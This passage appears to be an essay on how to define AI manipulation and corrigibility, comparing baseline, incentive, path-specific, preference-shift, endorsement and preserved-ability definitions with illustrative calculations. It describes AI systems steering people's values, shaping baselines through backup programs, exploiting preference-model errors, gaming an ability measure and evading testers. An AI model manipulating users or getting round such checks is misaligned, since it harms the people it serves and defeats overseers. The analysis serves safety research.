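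Armstrong considers a system that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. Designers might teach it to avoid tricks, threats and slanted information, but it could get the same results by methods nobody would think to forbid. He concludes that designers would have to judge the outcome instead, by comparing what the person ends up valuing with what she ideally should value. A system with access to that ideal could pursue it directly, so a rule against interference would add little.

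The chatbots that researchers have tested fall well short of the extreme case, and most of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured disappeared within a year. Armstrong also allows that a range of acceptable outcomes might be enough, in which case the system wouldn't need to know exactly what each person should value. Even so, if his argument is right, causal definitions may lose their main appeal, which was that nobody would have to write a list of good preferences.

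### Judging the motive instead

Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher whose idea of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility* that one can judge what the system is trying to do. A user could ask it what it wants to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants to convince her of something, she can tell it to stop. If it conceals this, more questions should turn up inconsistencies unless it tells an elaborate set of lies. Christiano thought the difference between an honest system and one that lies this way was sharp enough to test for. Armstrong answered that a system can mislead people with true statements. For example, the valet he described could say that he was helping his employer to write his will as well as possible.

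Rohin Shah applied Christiano's idea to the charity example. Under this version, a system is allowed to steer the billionaire towards administrative costs because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not because that would make charities easier for it to evaluate. This is close to the definition by incentive.

Such a rule stops the manipulative valet but leaves open where an honest one should begin. Suppose designers forbid a system to consider the effects of its words and tell it to use the shortest accurate introduction. If the shortest is about administrative costs, the system will send every undecided donor to charities with low overhead, although nobody intended this. Shah suggested that the system could list the ways it might persuade the billionaire and ask which he would endorse. That helps if he has views about how he wants to be persuaded, but otherwise his answer may also depend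 on how the system words the question.

The system could also choose among honest introductions at random. Armstrong expects that making a system indifferent to its influence would at best turn manipulation into a random walk, but that would still be a big improvement. If each conversation moves someone one point in a random direction, after a hundred conversations she will typically be about 10 points from where she started, while a system that always pushed the same way would have moved her 100. Random pushes also tend to cancel out across millions of users, so no charity or party gains much from them.

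Wei Dai described a failure that a test of motives would miss. An honest system tells a user that she should probably value something she currently doesn't, and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. Neither of them knows that the system overrates certain kinds of argument. It tries to explain these arguments clearly, which also makes them very convincing. She can get honest answers to every question she asks and still end up with the wrong view.

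Dai also asked whether the system should follow the user's original wishes or her current ones. Christiano chose her current wishes and accepted that the system could change them over time. He wrote that it should do so in the way she wants, so that she is no worse off than if she had reflected by herself. Dai replied that small errors about what she wants could compound. Many people also have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the system's tendencies would determine the direction.

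Christiano agreed that these problems were real but thought others were more urgent. He found it plausible that changes in work, schooling, religion and family life over the last few centuries had done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they didn't endorse. Dai expected AI to have a greater effect than any other change in communications technology, because once AI systems were superintelligent, most conversations between people would probably pass through them.

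A more recent incentive-based definition leaves the same gap. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives a system no incentive to avoid shutdown or "proper goal updates". But a system with such a goal could still, as a side effect, change which corrections people want, and somebody would then have to decide whether those corrections were proper.

### How search enlarges side effects

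Armstrong's random walk is the best case because it assumes that the system's choices favour no direction. In practice, the actions that score best may tend to shift people in a particular direction. Vivid writing, for example, might make a post both more enjoyable and more persuasive.

Suppose a feed ranks posts by how much a reader will enjoy them, and each post would also shift her values by some amount. The shift doesn't affect the ranking, so the feed has no incentive to cause it. Suppose also that the correlation between score and shift across posts is 0.3. If *m*ₙ is the average of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, the best of *n* posts shifts her values on average by

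0.3 · *m*ₙ

standard deviations. The table gives the results, with the scores also in standard deviations. Its last column shows how often the chosen post shifts her values in the direction associated with high scores.

| Posts searched | Average score of the best post | Average shift in values | Shifts in the associated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 84% |
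| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 94% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the correlation of 0.3 is invented rather than estimated from a real feed. The calculation assumes that the posts are independent of each other, but a million slight variations on one post would count as far fewer than a million options. It also assumes *joint normality*, meaning that score, shift and every weighted sum of the two follow bell curves. This rules out a correlation that is weaker or stronger among the very best posts than among ordinary ones, which might occur in a real feed.

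The earlier reader's chance of choosing article A depended on her feed. If one standard deviation is a change of 0.01 in that chance, the best of a million posts shifts it by about 0.015, which is as much as the system in the earlier example added at each step. A feed with no incentive to influence her could therefore move her as far as one with that incentive.

The shift grows slowly, though. Searching a million posts instead of a thousand adds only about half a standard deviation, and searching a trillion would bring the total to about 2.1. Under these assumptions, search makes side effects larger and more consistent, but not unlimited.

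Farquhar and colleagues compare protection against accidents and protection against attacks to safety and security in computing. If a program makes a user type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes her files, she is unlikely to delete them by accident, but an attacker can type the words too. A password would protect her against both. Path-specific objectives suit things that are safe but not secure in this sense, because a system with such an objective has no reason to attack them. However, a system that evaluates enough actions will eventually evaluate one that types the words, and will take it if it happens to score well.

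If the designers can measure the shift, they can remove the average effect with little loss of score. Suppose the feed ranks posts by score minus 0.3 times the shift. The average shift is then zero, and the best of a million posts still scores 4.64 instead of 4.86. Even if the measurements contain random errors as large as the shifts, the average shift stays at zero and the score falls only to 4.43. Limiting the search to ten posts instead leaves a shift of 0.46 and lowers the score to 1.54. On these assumptions, penalizing shifts is better than removing the incentive or limiting the search.

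### Errors that a search will find

Random errors did little harm in that calculation because they followed a bell curve and were independent of the score. A learned model can also make rare but enormous errors. Suppose a preference model is accurate about every post except one in a million, for which it wrongly predicts a perfect score and no shift in values. A feed that chooses from ten posts will encounter such a post about once in 100,000 choices, and one that chooses from a thousand will encounter one about once in 1,000. But a feed that searches a million posts will find at least one 63 per cent of the time and choose it whenever it does, so the model will be wrong about most of the posts that readers see.

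In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the learned model rated the recommender that had no penalty more than twice as highly as it should have, and a better optimizer would have more opportunity to find such errors. The company could avoid much of this by keeping the preference model out of the feed's objective and using it only to check the post the feed picks. If the feed's choices are independent of the model's errors, the model will be wrong about only one chosen post in a million. But if the feed can keep submitting posts until one passes, it is again searching for the model's errors.

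Designers can make such mistakes without any learned model. Harms's definition of power, which he has since withdrawn, subtracts a measure of how good the world is when a person's orders match her values. A system that could recognise those cases would raise its score by making the world terrible in them, while obeying orders that didn't match. People's orders usually match their values, so in practice the system would ruin the world. Harms noted that none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have spotted this, though few had examined the mathematics. A capable optimizer would in effect test the mathematics whenever it searched for a higher score.

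### Baselines and routes within the system's reach

A system could shape a one-step baseline by arranging a backup like the one in the loan example, where a broker's chatbot was ready to tell the same lie. Suppose the system sets up another program that will send the reader a partisan column whenever the system pauses. From then on, she gets the column whether the system sends it or pauses, so sending it doesn't count as influence under that baseline.

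Inaction rollouts would catch this trick. At the step when the system finishes the other program, the rollouts compare a future in which the program sends the column with one in which nobody sends it, and the system is penalized for the difference. This makes a one-step baseline with rollouts hard to exploit in this way, though it still misses gradual nudges.

A recommender can shape a random feed too. If it promotes angry posts for a year, creators will learn to write more of them, and a random selection of posts will become angrier. Readers whose preferences the recommender has changed will look more like readers of a random feed, so the measured distance between the two groups will shrink. Designers could prevent this by drawing the random feed from posts written before the recommender's launch, but those posts would soon be out of date.

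Armstrong and Gorman mention a kind of baseline that a system can't influence. The designers pick a random future event and have the system act as though it will turn out a particular way. Nothing the system does now can affect the event, and the event shares no information with anything the system can observe. This suits a question such as whether a shutdown signal will arrive, but it is of little use for a reader's political opinions, which develop over years through what she reads and the people she meets.

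Missing routes are mainly a problem for definitions that depend on a graph. A penalty on the total effect includes routes that nobody drew, if someone can observe the result. If a feed changes a reader's opinions by changing who her friends are, her opinions still end up far from the baseline. A rule that only forbids the path from post to opinion to click doesn't cover that route. As the mace example showed, a system can also use a missing variable as a proxy for one that the designers have frozen. Armstrong and Gorman expect more data and better learning algorithms to reduce this problem, but they think the learned model will still tend to favour the actions that earned the most before the designers froze anything.

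### Six kinds of definition compared

In the table, "holds" means the ability alone doesn't make the definition's verdict wrong. The last column gives the assumption that seems likely to fail first as the system becomes more capable.

| Definition | Foresight | Missing routes | Shaped baselines | Model errors | Assumption that fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a baseline | Detects influence, but not whether it is welcome | Holds | Fails if the system can affect the baseline | Fails where forecasts are wrong | The baseline is outside the system's reach |
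| No control incentive | Forbids choosing words for their effect, but allows side effects | Fails | Holds, since the path test uses no baseline | Trained system may act on a proxy | The diagram includes every variable the system can use |
| Path-specific objective | Same as for no control incentive | Fails | Holds if the default doesn't depend on the action | Fails if the default is badly estimated | Side effects are harmless |
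| Penalized preference shifts | Counts side effects, but not whether they are welcome | Holds for changes that clicks reveal | Fails if the system shapes the random feed | Fails | The preference model is accurate for the actions the system chooses |
| Endorsement | Fails | Fails if the person never learns of the route | Fails if the system changes how she judges | Fails if a model predicts her approval | Her approval is independent evidence |
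| Preserved ability | Holds for settled goals | Holds | Depends on the off state | Fails where predicted behaviour is wrong | She has settled goals that the system leaves alone |

A path-specific objective also has the missing-variable problem, but its reliance on side effects being harmless will probably cause trouble earlier. The shifts in the calculation above can occur even if designers draw a perfect graph.

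Endorsement is the weakest of the six definitions against a system with foresight. A system that can predict what a person will say after each possible conversation can choose one that ends with her approval. Asking her beforehand gives some protection, but the wording of the question can also affect her answer.

The preserved ability definition handles foreseen answers better than the other definitions do. Suppose one donor cares about animals and another about medicine. If both give to whichever charity the system mentions first, it has obstructed at least one of them. If each gives to a charity that fits his concerns, the system has obstructed neither, even if it knew the result in advance. Designers can therefore distinguish foreseeing a choice from making it. The definition doesn't help with the billionaire who wanted the valet to teach him what to care about, since he has no settled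 goal that the system could serve or obstruct.

The system can also affect the off state, as the chatbot did when it took over a user's bank accounts, unless designers add something like Carey and Everitt's caution condition.

A measure of ability can also fail if a system optimizes it directly. Turner proposed measuring how much people could influence a system's policy. A commenter pointed out that a system could score well by accepting changes only to its behaviour in situations that would never arise. Turner had offered the measure as a way to understand one part of corrigibility and had warned that it was unsafe for a capable system to optimize.

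None of the definitions in the table holds in every case, but they fail in different cases, so combining them could help. Removing the reward for changing people removes the system's reason to look for ways to do it. A separate check on preference shifts could then catch many of the remaining side effects. The combination would still miss large, accidental changes that the preference model doesn't detect, but the system would not be trained to find them.

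### How capable does the optimizer have to be?

These tests may be stricter than designers need. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI systems with even slightly wrong motives would be dangerous because the systems would pursue those motives so effectively. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies that safe systems don't need motives we would be happy to see optimized extremely hard, because designers shouldn't build systems that pursue long-term outcomes in that way. Its author worries less about systems of intermediate capability, which could help with safety research before more powerful systems exist. In terms of the table, a definition may fail against a search through a million options and still be good enough for a system that compares ten.

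Whether designers can keep the search small depends on the product. A recommender can choose only from posts that exist, and its operator can shorten the list. A chatbot writes its own messages, and even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of twenty words, though most are nonsense. Training favours some sequences over others according to how well they score, though no chatbot compares them all. An operator could limit a chatbot to approved messages, but that would remove most of what makes it useful.

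Greater capability could also help the people who enforce a definition. Koen Holtman joked that a future superintelligent system might build a mind-reading ray to learn a user's original opinions. Better forecasts would improve every definition that depends on a baseline or a preference model, but only if the forecaster reports honestly and the overseer's forecasts keep up with the system's own. If the system understands people much better than the overseer does, it can still find actions the overseer misjudges.

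Designers might also not need a formula. Many people can recognise manipulation even though they can't define it, and a system trained on enough examples might learn to do the same. Armstrong finds it very plausible that a system could learn to recognise and avoid clear cases such as trickery, threats and emotional abuse. He also hopes that weaker forms of corrigibility could make AI advisers safer while people use them to work out what a more powerful system should aim for.

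Harms relies more heavily on examples. He thinks corrigibility is simple enough for a system to learn, even though his own formula for it failed. He would begin with uncontroversial examples from a narrow range of tasks and train the system to be passive in unfamiliar situations, so that its mistakes would usually be cautious ones. But passivity can do harm, as it did when the chatbot paused before giving a patient the reassuring evidence. The people who supply the examples would also disagree about what counts as manipulation, so the system might learn a muddle of their views. Dai saw no assurance that it would apply them sensibly to new cases.

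There was almost no evidence on this approach by October 2025, when Harms gave an interview published by Robert Wilbin. According to its introduction, nobody had yet built a benchmark, trained a model or published a paper that tested Harms's proposal in practice. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms defends the proposal against Jeremy Gillen. Both expect superintelligent AI to threaten human extinction soon. Harms thinks aiming for corrigibility is the most plausible way to build it without losing control, while Gillen doubts that an early attempt would make a superintelligent system behave any better.

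Harms has since become more pessimistic about one part of the plan, partly because of conversations with Gillen. He had hoped that developers could train an imperfect system, notice its faults and correct them. He now compares this to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic who replaces parts until the noise stops may have fixed the fault or only silenced it, and normally finds out by driving the car. Developers who train a system until testers can no longer catch it manipulating anyone face the same uncertainty, but using a sufficiently capable system to find out could do irreversible harm.
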